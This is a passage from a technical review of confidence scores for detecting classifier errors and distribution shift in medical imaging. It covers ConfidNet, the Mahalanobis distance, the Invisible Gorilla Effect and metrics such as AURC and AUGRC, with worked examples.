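The probability a model assigns to the true class would be an excellent score for detecting errors if it were available. If that probability is above 1/2, the prediction is right because no other class can have a higher one. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong because some other class must have a higher one. Between those limits, the prediction could be right or wrong. With two classes, both limits are 1/2, so the true-class probability separates right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, except when there is an exact tie.

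In use, of course, nobody knows the true class, so ConfidNet has to estimate the probability from the image. The developers first train the classifier and freeze it. They then feed its internal features into five further layers that output a number ĉ between 0 and 1, and adjust those layers to minimize the average squared error over the training images:

- Loss = average of (ĉ(x) − p_true(x))²

Finally, they fine-tune a copy of the classifier's earlier layers for ConfidNet's use, leaving the original classifier's predictions unchanged.

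Corbière and colleagues illustrate the result with two photographs of house numbers. The classifier misread the first number and read the second correctly, but the dropout predictions had almost identical entropy on both (0.787 and 0.786). ConfidNet's scores were 0.449 for the misread number and 0.894 for the other. The maximum probability was also lower for the misread number, but the gap was smaller (0.596 and 0.816).

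ConfidNet has few errors to learn from, because a modern network gets nearly all its training images right and its true-class probabilities there are mostly close to 1. Training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data instead usually made it worse, because an accurate classifier makes few errors on a small held-out set too. Predicting a probability instead of "right" or "wrong" helped a little, perhaps because even a correct prediction then gives some information about how close it came to being wrong.

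Of these scores, ConfidNet's is the most direct attempt at failure detection. But it learns what errors look like from the training data, and its loss function does not ensure that the estimate stays reliable on images from a new scanner.

### Distance from the training images

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the class probabilities and compares an image's features with those of the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced it as a confidence score for neural networks. In its basic form, the calculation has five steps:

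1. Run every training image through the classifier and record its features at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, z.
2. Calculate the mean of these lists for each class, μ_c.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together.
4. For a new image, calculate the squared distance to each class, d_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
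5. Take the smallest d_c and put a minus sign in front, so that a high score means a familiar image.

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure uses the Σ⁻¹ in step 4 to divide each difference by the normal variation in that direction. A difference in a feature that barely varies therefore counts for much more than the same difference in one that varies a lot. The original method also shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class and combines scores from several layers.

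The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest class, relative to their usual spread. Although the formula uses class labels, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without them worked almost as well, and concludes that the score does not depend on how confident the classifier is. This independence helps when a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, but it also removes the most obvious link between the score and the model's errors.

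An early medical use was to reject the wrong kind of image. *FRODO* (2019) used the features of a model trained on frontal chest X-rays to detect side views and images that were not chest X-rays.

### Two images with opposite scores

A small invented example shows how the two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose a skin lesion model computes only two features. The first averages −1 for benign lesions and +1 for malignant ones. The second reflects the colour tone of the photograph, averages 0 for both classes and has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Both features have a variance of 1 within each class and vary independently. If they follow normal distributions and the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier is:

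- p(malignant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2z_1))

Image A shows a malignant lesion photographed with a new camera that adds a strong colour cast. Image B shows a lesion photographed at one of the training clinics.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Features (z_1, z_2) | (2, 6) | (0, 0) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 37 | 1 |

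The model correctly classifies image A as malignant with 98% probability, because the colour cast does not affect the feature it uses. But the image's squared distance from the malignant mean is (2 − 1)² + 6² = 37, which is larger than for practically any training image. Image B is very ordinary, since about 60% of the training images are further from the mean of their own class. But it lies exactly on the boundary between the classes, so the model's answer is no better than chance.

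If the safeguard can defer only one of these images, it will defer B if it uses maximum probability or entropy, and A if it uses Mahalanobis distance. Deferring B is right for failure detection, and deferring A is right for shift detection. ConfidNet's target would be 0.98 for A and 0.5 for B, but it wasn't trained on features like those of A, so its output for A is unpredictable.

Both kinds of score can also fail on the same image. Image C shows a skin disease that is neither of the model's classes but has the features (2, 0). The model assigns a 98% probability to malignant, and the squared distance is only 1, so either safeguard would accept the image.

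### When new classes look familiar

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that cases like image C are unavoidable with these scores, because doubt about the label and unusual features are both different from coming from another distribution. A classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart, which may not include those that distinguish a new class.

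Researchers trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

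These are small models with few classes, so the team also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. With features from the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest dataset was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

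Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the features it receives, so a curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might reduce the error. But an ordinary detector has a harder task than the oracle because it isn't trained on the unfamiliar images.

Uncertainty scores can also be high for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the model is uncertain because more than one label could be right. When the team used uncertainty scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

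Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between models can also fail to detect unfamiliar images, even though it sets aside the ambiguity in the image. With unlimited training data, there would be no doubt about the right model, so the epistemic uncertainty that this disagreement measures would disappear, but unfamiliar images would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was about as poor as a single model's confidence.

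The same thing can happen with chest X-rays. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) tested several scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. The Mahalanobis distance was the best score from a single network, with an AUROC of 0.984. They then trained a network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs and showed it X-rays of patients with fractures. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell to 0.580, below the 0.678 of the maximum softmax probability. A plot of the network's features showed the fractures overlapping heavily with the two training classes. The network's training did not require it to recognize fractures, just as the earlier model's training did not require it to tell cats from dogs.

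One result in the same study is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' argument. A method called ODIN changes every pixel slightly, in whichever direction raises the highest class probability, and then measures that probability again. It is based on the assumption that confidence will rise more for familiar images. Berger and colleagues found that it detected the fractures with an AUROC of 0.841, so the classifier must have held some useful information that the other scores did not capture. But ODIN has not been reliable elsewhere. On skin photographs with rulers, Anthony and Kamnitsas measured AUROCs of 0.646 with one network design and 0.520 with another, even after tuning it on the unfamiliar images.

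### A different complaint from "shift is the wrong goal"

Li and colleagues argue that these scores are bad at detecting shift, while Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting shift is the wrong goal. One can accept either criticism without the other. A score that perfectly separated dogs from cats, aeroplanes and trucks would answer the first criticism but not the second, because the safeguard would still accept every cat that the model mistook for a truck.

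Low confidence on a photograph of several objects, for instance, hurts shift detection but helps failure detection, because the model may well choose a label that the dataset counts as wrong. But a dog that the model confidently calls a cat is a problem for both goals, because it is both an undetected shift and a silent failure.

The two groups agree more about covariate shift. Like Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, Li and colleagues often prefer a model that can handle images from a new hospital to one that flags them. Designers deliberately build networks whose predictions change little when an image's appearance changes, so those predictions are a poor way to detect such changes. Training a network to detect outliers can also make it worse at handling changes in appearance. When the team trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers, its accuracy on familiar classes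 with an altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

### Where to measure the distance

A network discards information from layer to layer, so a distance score measured at the last layer may miss something that was detectable earlier. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs, using only X-rays without medical devices, and then tested it on X-rays of patients with pacemakers. The Mahalanobis distance detected the pacemaker images with an AUROC of 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly measure it, and 0.751 at the best layer.

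No single layer worked best for every kind of unfamiliar image. When Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a model only on men and tested it on women, the AUROC rose from 0.556 at the last hidden layer to 0.722 at another layer, which wasn't the one that suited pacemakers. They also added artificial grey squares and white rings to X-rays, and found that the mix of layers that worked best for one shape made the other harder to detect. A hospital therefore can't choose the best layer without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image it will get. They suggest running several detectors at different depths and treating an image as unfamiliar if any of them flags it, although each detector then needs its own threshold.

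Choosing the right features within a layer is just as hard. Li and colleagues found that detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting a given set of unfamiliar images. But the best directions for one set could make detection worse on another.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

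The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. This may explain why it detected red ink on skin photographs much better than black ink, even though red ink looks more like a lesion. Anthony and colleagues named this pattern, in which stranger-looking markings are harder to detect, the Invisible Gorilla Effect. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

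To see how general the effect was, they labelled 11,355 images from three public datasets by the colour of the artefact (an unwanted mark or object, such as ink or a colour chart). They tested 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations. On the real skin photographs, methods that use internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour was unlike that of a lesion. Methods based on the model's output or its last features lost 1.5 points.

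The team also used chest X-rays to test whether the target's colour was the cause. They trained one set of models to detect enlarged hearts on unaltered X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another on copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then added small squares of varying brightness. The models were better at detecting squares that were similar in brightness to the hearts they had been trained on. Since only the heart's brightness differed between the two sets, this is good evidence that the target's appearance affects what the detector can find.

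The size of the effect is less certain. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. The gap was much smaller with colour charts, which had hundreds of images in each group. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.967 for chart colours similar to a lesion and 0.954 for other colours. The advantage of red ink also disappeared at some layers of the network.

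The proposed explanation goes back to Σ⁻¹. It is possible to describe the features using a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own variance λ_k in the training data. If a_k is how far an image lies from the class mean in direction k, the squared Mahalanobis distance is:

- d = a_1²/λ_1 + a_2²/λ_2 + …

In the example with two features, image A's colour cast moved it 6 units in a direction with a variance of 1, which added 36 to its squared distance. If the training photographs had varied more in colour tone, with a variance of 36, the same cast would have added only 1. The squared distance would have been 2 instead of 37, and image A would have seemed like an ordinary photograph.

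Anthony and colleagues measured how well each direction separated artefacts with lesion-like colours from the rest. The directions most sensitive to colour tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change in colour may add little to the distance. The researchers then used the colour charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions, removed these from the features and retested the detector on ink. The AUROC rose from 0.636 to 0.758 for green, purple and black ink, but only from 0.770 to 0.775 for red ink.

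That supports the explanation, but the explanation is probably incomplete. Discounting colour explains why black ink might go unnoticed, but not why red ink should stand out more. Detectors that the team classed as external to the classifier also lost 6.8 points on average, though the loss varied widely between detectors. Removing the colour-sensitive directions did not help every feature-based method, and it made one much worse.

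### Artefacts that raise confidence

The performance of confidence scores fell less when the colour changed, but they were often poor at detecting artefacts of any colour. They rely on the model being less sure of its answer when an image contains something unfamiliar. Anthony and Kamnitsas studied rulers and written annotations and found that an artefact can make the model more confident instead. This happened both when the artefact led the model to the right diagnosis and when it led to a wrong one.

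They suggest that an artefact may resemble a pattern that went with one of the classes in the training data, such as a particular arrangement of light and dark, so the model treats it as evidence for that class. They also point to earlier theoretical work showing that networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero for any negative input, can assign high confidence to images far from the training data. The two-feature model behaves similarly. An image with a first feature of 20 would be far from any lesion in its training data, but the formula gives a probability of malignancy so close to 1 that no practical confidence threshold would reject the image.

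Only two photographs illustrate the rise in confidence, so it is unclear how often this happens. But the maximum softmax probability was no better than guessing at detecting rulers, so overall the model was about as confident with a ruler in the picture as without one.

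## How should a detector of wrong predictions be scored?

Published results make it hard to tell which confidence score detects the most errors, because the four fields that Jaeger and colleagues compared each test their methods differently.

| Field | Usual measure | Usual test images |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | Failure AUROC | Familiar images |
| OOD detection | OOD AUROC | Familiar images and images of new classes |
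| Selective classification | Error rate among accepted cases at a chosen coverage | Familiar images |
| Uncertainty quantification | Log loss or Brier score | Mostly familiar images |

Log loss and the Brier score both compare the model's class probabilities with the truth. Log loss averages −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. The Brier score uses squared differences instead.

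Jaeger and colleagues identify three pitfalls and draw a requirement from each:

- The measures shut out some of the competition. Log loss needs class probabilities, so it can't grade a Mahalanobis distance, and failure AUROC gives misleading comparisons when a method changes the classifier itself. They therefore ask for one measure that works for any confidence score and takes account of its effect on the classifier.
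- The tests cover few causes of failure. OOD researchers test almost only on new classes, and the other three fields almost only on familiar images. A known disease on a new scanner falls between the two, and hardly anyone tested for it. They want a wide range of shifts, like the ones researchers already use to test whether classifiers stay accurate.
- Most OOD papers grade their methods on the outlier label. Like Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues want the classifier's actual errors to be the labels instead.

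### Familiar errors in the OOD test

On the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) test, a safeguard's score gets credit for accepting familiar images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a test contains four familiar images and two images of a new disease, and the model is wrong on one of the familiar images. One safeguard ranks the three correct predictions highest, the new-disease images next, and the familiar error lowest. Another ranks the familiar error highest, followed by the three correct predictions and then the new-disease images.

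| Order, from highest to lowest confidence | OOD AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, two new-disease images, familiar error | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Familiar error, three correct, two new-disease images | 1.00 | 0.67 |

There are eight ways to pair a familiar image with a new one. In the top row, the safeguard separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. Doing so places the familiar error below both new-disease images, so the safeguard loses two of the eight pairs on the OOD test. The safeguard in the bottom row gets a perfect score on that test, although it gives its highest confidence to a wrong prediction.

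### When a worse classifier gets a better result

Failure AUROC avoids this by comparing correct predictions with wrong ones:

- Failure AUROC = (pairs in which the correct prediction has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / (correct predictions × wrong predictions)

The measure is easy to interpret, but it looks only at how well the score ranks the errors, however many there are.

Suppose a model classifies ten images and gets only one wrong, the one with the sixth-highest confidence. Five of the nine correct predictions rank above the error, so failure AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56. A developer then adds a new confidence method that requires retraining. The retrained model assigns each image the same confidence as before, but it also gets the two images with the lowest confidence wrong. The seven correct predictions and three errors form 21 pairs, and the correct prediction ranks higher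 in 19 of them, so failure AUROC rises to 0.90.

The new system is no better than the old one, since at any threshold it lets through at least as many errors. The figure rose because the two extra errors are easy to catch. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a related measure, average precision with errors as the target, is typically best at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

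Researchers can report accuracy next to failure AUROC, which makes the problem visible. But if one method has better accuracy and another has better failure AUROC, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Averaging the error rate over all thresholds

Jaeger and colleagues proposed settling this with AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which researchers in selective classification had already defined but seldom used as their main measure. To calculate it, sort the n predictions from most to least confident and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. This is the selective risk if the system accepts exactly k cases. Then:

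- AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

Lower is better. With four predictions and one error, the result depends on where the error falls:

| Position of the error | R_1 | R_2 | R_3 | R_4 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (most confident) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.06 |

Accuracy is 75% in every row, and only the ranking differs. AURC isn't zero in the last row because the model still made a mistake, which a system that accepts every image will miss. AURC therefore measures both the model's errors and the failure to catch them. In the example with ten images, it gets worse after retraining, from 0.065 to 0.096, as it should.

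Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely.

Whether ConfidNet, the network that learns to predict the true-class probability, outperformed Monte Carlo dropout depended on the measure. Its inventors reported that it had a better failure AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the lower (better) AURC, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053) and more clearly on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073).

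Results from different papers are not always comparable, even when the metric has the same name. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that its way of normalizing the area gives slightly larger values than the usual one. Tied scores cause more trouble. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public program ordered tied predictions arbitrarily, which added noise. Ties are common because computers round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the failure AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.859 when the probabilities were calculated in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit.

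### How much should a confident error count?

In the table of four predictions, moving the error from last place to third adds 0.08 to AURC, but moving it from second to first adds 0.25. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. Jaeger is a co-author, so the paper partly corrects his own earlier recommendation.

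Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk. In the invented clinic with 200 X-rays, selective risk was 3.1%, which is the right number to tell a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. A patient whose image hasn't gone through the system yet should instead be told the share of silent failures among all cases, which was 2.5%. Traub and colleagues call this share the generalized risk. They argue that it is the right quantity to average over thresholds, because a score for the whole system shouldn't assume that the system has already accepted the case.

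Selective risk and generalized risk differ greatly at low coverage. If the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and generalized risk starts at 0.1%.

In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed that each error adds to AURC in proportion to −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of images with the same or lower confidence. If one averages the generalized risk instead, the error's weight is G.

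| Where the error ranks in confidence | Weight with selective risk | Weight with generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the median (G = 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| At the edge of the top 10% (G = 0.9) | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| At the edge of the top 1% (G = 0.99) | 4.61 | 0.99 |

With selective risk, an error at the edge of the top 1% counts almost seven times as much as one at the median, compared with about twice as much with generalized risk.

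AUGRC is the area under the generalized curve. Like AURC, it is lower for better systems, and it can't exceed 1/2. For a test set of n predictions, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) computes AUGRC by numbering the predictions from r = 0 for the most confident and summing (n − r − ½)/n² over the errors. With four predictions and one error, AUGRC is 0.22 if the error is the most confident prediction, then 0.16, 0.09 and 0.03 as the error moves down the ranking, falling by 1/16 with each step.

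Three invented systems with ten predictions each show what this changes:

| Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The system with three errors is less accurate than the one with errors at 1 and 10 and ranks its errors worse, yet it has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues require that a measure improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AUGRC meets this requirement, but AURC does not.

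### The formula for AUGRC

AUGRC depends only on accuracy (acc) and failure AUROC:

- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

To see why, draw one image at random as the patient's, draw a second at random, and use the second image's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the model is wrong about the patient's image and the system accepts the prediction anyway. There are two ways this can happen:

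- The model is wrong on the patient's image and right on the other, which has probability (1 − acc) · acc. The system accepts the error if it has the higher confidence of the two, which has probability 1 − AUROC_f.
- The model is wrong on both, which has probability (1 − acc)². By symmetry, the patient's image has the higher confidence half the time.

Adding these gives the formula. A useless score, with a failure AUROC of 0.5, gives an AUGRC of half the error rate, while a perfect one leaves only ½(1 − acc)².

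Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems. One has an accuracy of 0.90 and a failure AUROC of 0.85. The other has an accuracy of 0.93 and a failure AUROC of 0.80.

- 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.0135 + 0.0050 = 0.0185
- 0.20 × 0.93 × 0.07 + ½ × 0.07² = 0.0130 + 0.0025 = 0.0155

Averaged over all levels of coverage, silent failures make up 1.85% of all cases with the less accurate system and about 1.55% with the more accurate one, even though the more accurate system is worse at ranking cases. The less accurate system would need a failure AUROC of about 0.88 to match it.

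### Does the choice change the winner?

Traub and colleagues recalculated the results of an earlier benchmark with 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, a score the network learns during training, rose from eighth place to third. It had better accuracy and ranked predictions better than the entropy of dropout predictions did, but a handful of very confident errors had worsened its AURC. The team found that the images behind those errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

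Medical datasets can also have wrong labels. Bungert and colleagues suspected that one skin lesion was mislabeled. If the model is right and the label is wrong, AURC gives some of its heaviest penalties to correct predictions.

But changing the measure doesn't always change the ranking. All 13 scores kept the same rank on the familiar test images of CAMELYON17, a dataset of lymph node tissue and the only medical dataset of the six. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared 14 methods and found that the two kinds of area ranked them almost identically, with one exception.

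AUGRC also adds nothing to failure AUROC when the scores being compared all apply to one unchanged classifier. Accuracy is then the same for every score, so the two measures rank the scores identically. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes this and does not present AUGRC as independent support for its results. AUGRC is useful when a method changes the classifier, as dropout, ensembles and retraining do.

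Medical researchers haven't settled on one measure. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reported both AURC and AUGRC, while *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used failure AUROC and AURC.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A score can be calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and vice versa. If a model is right on 90% of images and gives a confidence of 0.9 every time, its score is perfectly calibrated but is the same for right and wrong answers. If it instead gives 0.52 for every right answer and 0.51 for every wrong one, the score ranks them perfectly despite being badly calibrated.

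Jaeger and colleagues argue that a safeguard with a threshold needs its score only to rank cases. A hospital can run the model on a set of labelled images and choose a threshold that defers 20% of cases, or one that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted cases. Neither choice requires the score to be a probability. They also object to log loss and the Brier score because these mix calibration and ranking in one number.

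Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, take the opposite view and consider it a major flaw that AURC and its variants ignore calibration. They suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral a penalty of γ. The expected penalty is then lowest if the user accepts a prediction only when its probability of being wrong is at most γ. A user who knows γ can apply this rule directly, without labelled images, but only if the score is a trustworthy probability.

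Their own measure averages the resulting cost over a range of values of γ, and a setting n determines which values count most. With n = 0, cheap deferral gets the most weight. If u is the model's stated probability of being wrong and there are many classes, the cost is:

- u for a correct prediction
- u + ln(1/u) for a wrong one

The penalty for a wrong answer is about 4.6 if the model estimated a 1% chance of being wrong, and about 1.2 if it estimated a 50% chance. With n = 1, the penalty for the more confident mistake would be only about 2.

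Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, which is true of much of medicine. This setting penalizes confident errors logarithmically, and Traub and colleagues object to AURC for doing the same. But the penalty at n = 0 depends on the model's probability for the prediction, whereas AURC's depends on how the prediction ranks against the others. A model that is unsure about everything can avoid the first penalty if its probabilities are low, but it can't avoid AURC's, because some prediction always ranks first.

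Whether a detector should be scored on ranking alone or also on calibration depends on who uses its output. A hospital that wants to defer a fixed share of its images only needs them ranked by how likely the prediction is to be wrong. A clinician who reads "97% confident" on a screen and acts on it also needs that figure to be calibrated. Reporting ranking and calibration separately, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) does, serves both users.

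### Scoring new diseases

When a test includes new classes, the unified protocol of Jaeger and colleagues counts every image of a new class as a failure. It removes images of familiar classes that the model misclassified and calculates the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on the rest. If those images stayed in, the score would also depend on how well the detector catches errors on familiar classes.

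In the earlier example with six images, this leaves three correct predictions and two images of the new disease. Both safeguards rank these five perfectly, so both get an AURC of 0.13. The classifier's accuracy still affects the score. If the model had also been right on the fourth familiar image, that image would have stayed in the test, and a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of 0.09.

The drawback is that the test no longer distinguishes the two safeguards, although one of them was most confident about a mistake. A developer has to run a separate test on familiar images to find this difference. With all six images included, the AURCs would be 0.19 and 0.50.

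*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures, DS-AURC and DS-F1, that count both accepted images of new classes and accepted wrong predictions on familiar images as failures. A system can use two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar images and one for likely errors. In one comparison, a training method called CutMix improved OOD detection but worsened AURC on familiar images, and ordinary training scored better overall on the joint measures.

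These joint measures slightly overrate systems with two scores. They use the best pair of thresholds found on the test images, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, even if that score is useless. A hospital, however, has to set both thresholds before its patients arrive. The result of any joint test also depends on how many new-class images the researchers include, and few researchers know how many a clinic would see.

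### What an average hides from a clinic

AURC and AUGRC average over every level of coverage, including levels that no clinic would choose. A hospital that wants to automate most of its readings gains nothing from a system's good performance when it defers 90% of them.

The invented system with errors at positions 1 and 10 has the same AUGRC as the one with errors at positions 5 and 6, but which is better depends on how many cases the clinic accepts. If it accepts the four most confident predictions out of ten, the system with errors at 5 and 6 lets no errors through, and the other lets one through. If it accepts six, the system with errors at 5 and 6 lets two through, and the other still lets through only one.

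This also happens with real data. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared two confidence scores on a task of matching disease names to database entries. One score did better over the whole curve, but the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at an operating point of 10%. There were too few data to settle either comparison.

Traub and colleagues accept this limit. They propose AUGRC for developing and comparing methods, and recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold for a particular application. They suggest averaging over only the remaining thresholds if a clinic can rule some out.

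Results at single thresholds also show how much work reviewers would have. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that finds the tissue on scanned microscope slides and flags doubtful results for review. With a target risk of 10%, it flagged 31.4% of the test slides and caught 61.9% of the failed groups of slides. Unflagged failures remained in 11 of 113 groups, compared with an average of 16 if it had flagged slides at random. With a target of 5%, they remained in only 3 groups, but people would have had to review 69% of the groups. A laboratory manager can base a decision on these figures more easily than on an AUGRC of 0.0185.

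### Missed disease and false alarms

All the calculations so far count a missed cancer the same as a false alarm. *UtilityBench* (2026), which is about language models, proves that a better ranking of errors can't fix this. If two systems make their errors at the same positions in the ranking, they have the same AURC, even if one system's errors are trivial and the other's are disastrous. The same is true of any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers, including failure AUROC and the usual AUGRC. A system with more harmful errors can even have a better AURC than one with less harmful errors.

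One remedy is to weight errors by severity in the generalized risk. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept any error function, so a developer could count a missed cancer as 10 and a false alarm as 1, though someone would still have to justify those weights. The formula with accuracy and failure AUROC would then no longer apply, because it holds only when every error counts the same. Researchers can also use AUGRC for segmentation, where an outline can be partly right.

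Other researchers count only the dangerous errors. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) defines a high-risk misprediction as a case in which a tube is badly placed but the system confidently reports only "normal" for that type of tube. The paper found none in any of its three tube categories. It counts possible misses separately when the system's output showed some uncertainty, because a clinician would have had a reason to look again.

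*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) applies the idea to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The study pooled 39,970 retinal photographs from three public datasets and divided the disease grades into "safe" and "critical". Its main measure is the critical false negative rate, which is the share of accepted critical cases that the model classifies as safe. The rate is calculated at each level of coverage and summarized as the area under the resulting curve.

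They also built a confidence score to suit this measure. Ordinary mutual information shows how much repeated predictions disagree, but not whether they disagree about two harmless grades or about a harmless and a dangerous one. Their score splits the disagreement by class. If the predicted probability of class k has mean μ_k and variance σ_k² over 30 runs of the network, its share is:

- C_k = σ_k² / (2μ_k)

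A probability that is always near zero can't vary much, so dividing by μ_k keeps rare classes from contributing almost nothing. Deferring cases by C_k for the critical grades reduced the area by 34.7% compared with deferring them by mutual information.

That is a large improvement on the error that matters most, but the measure doesn't count false alarms. A model that labelled every eye critical would have a critical false negative rate of zero and send every patient for treatment. The figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the number of deferrals.

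## Which scores catch the most errors across shifts?

Three benchmarks from 2022 and 2023 compared a wide range of confidence scores on the same images. In each, newer and more elaborate scores did not consistently beat the highest class probability, or softmax score, which is the simplest score and requires no extra computation.

### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Most images that a model receives in a hospital resemble its training data, but it still gets some of them wrong. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) noted that researchers had mostly tested new scores on unfamiliar images or on calibration. They compared nine scores on six datasets to see whether the scores also catch errors on familiar images. Three datasets had 28-by-28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs on abdominal CT. The other three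 had larger images: chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of the retina.

The scores included dropout, ensembles, ConfidNet and TrustScore. TrustScore measures distances between the new image and the training images in the network's feature space. It divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. A high value means the new image is much closer to an example of the predicted class than to one of any other class.

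Training with dropout changes a model even if dropout is turned off at test time, and some earlier comparisons computed the softmax baseline from a model trained without it. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their models with dropout and turned it on at test time only for the dropout scores. They measured failure AUROC and the share of errors each score missed when its threshold was set to flag 20% of the correct predictions.

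No score consistently beat softmax on either measure. Repeating the less compute-intensive part of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result. Ensembles of three networks classified better on all six datasets (accuracy on the abdominal organs rose from 90.2% to 92.1%) but were not consistently better at ranking the remaining errors. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The network's features separated the classes less cleanly on those two, which makes the nearest neighbours a poor guide.

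The scores were much better than guessing, with a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But at a 20% false alarm rate, they still missed a very large share of the errors on most datasets.

### Adding corruptions, new hospitals and new classes

Jaeger and colleagues also tested scores from all four research fields on shifted images. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses six datasets: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, everyday photographs grouped into broad classes, animals photographed by camera traps, and the CAMELYON lymph node images. Some test images are corrupted, some show an unseen kind of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape, and some belong to new classes. For CAMELYON, the shift is a change of hospital.

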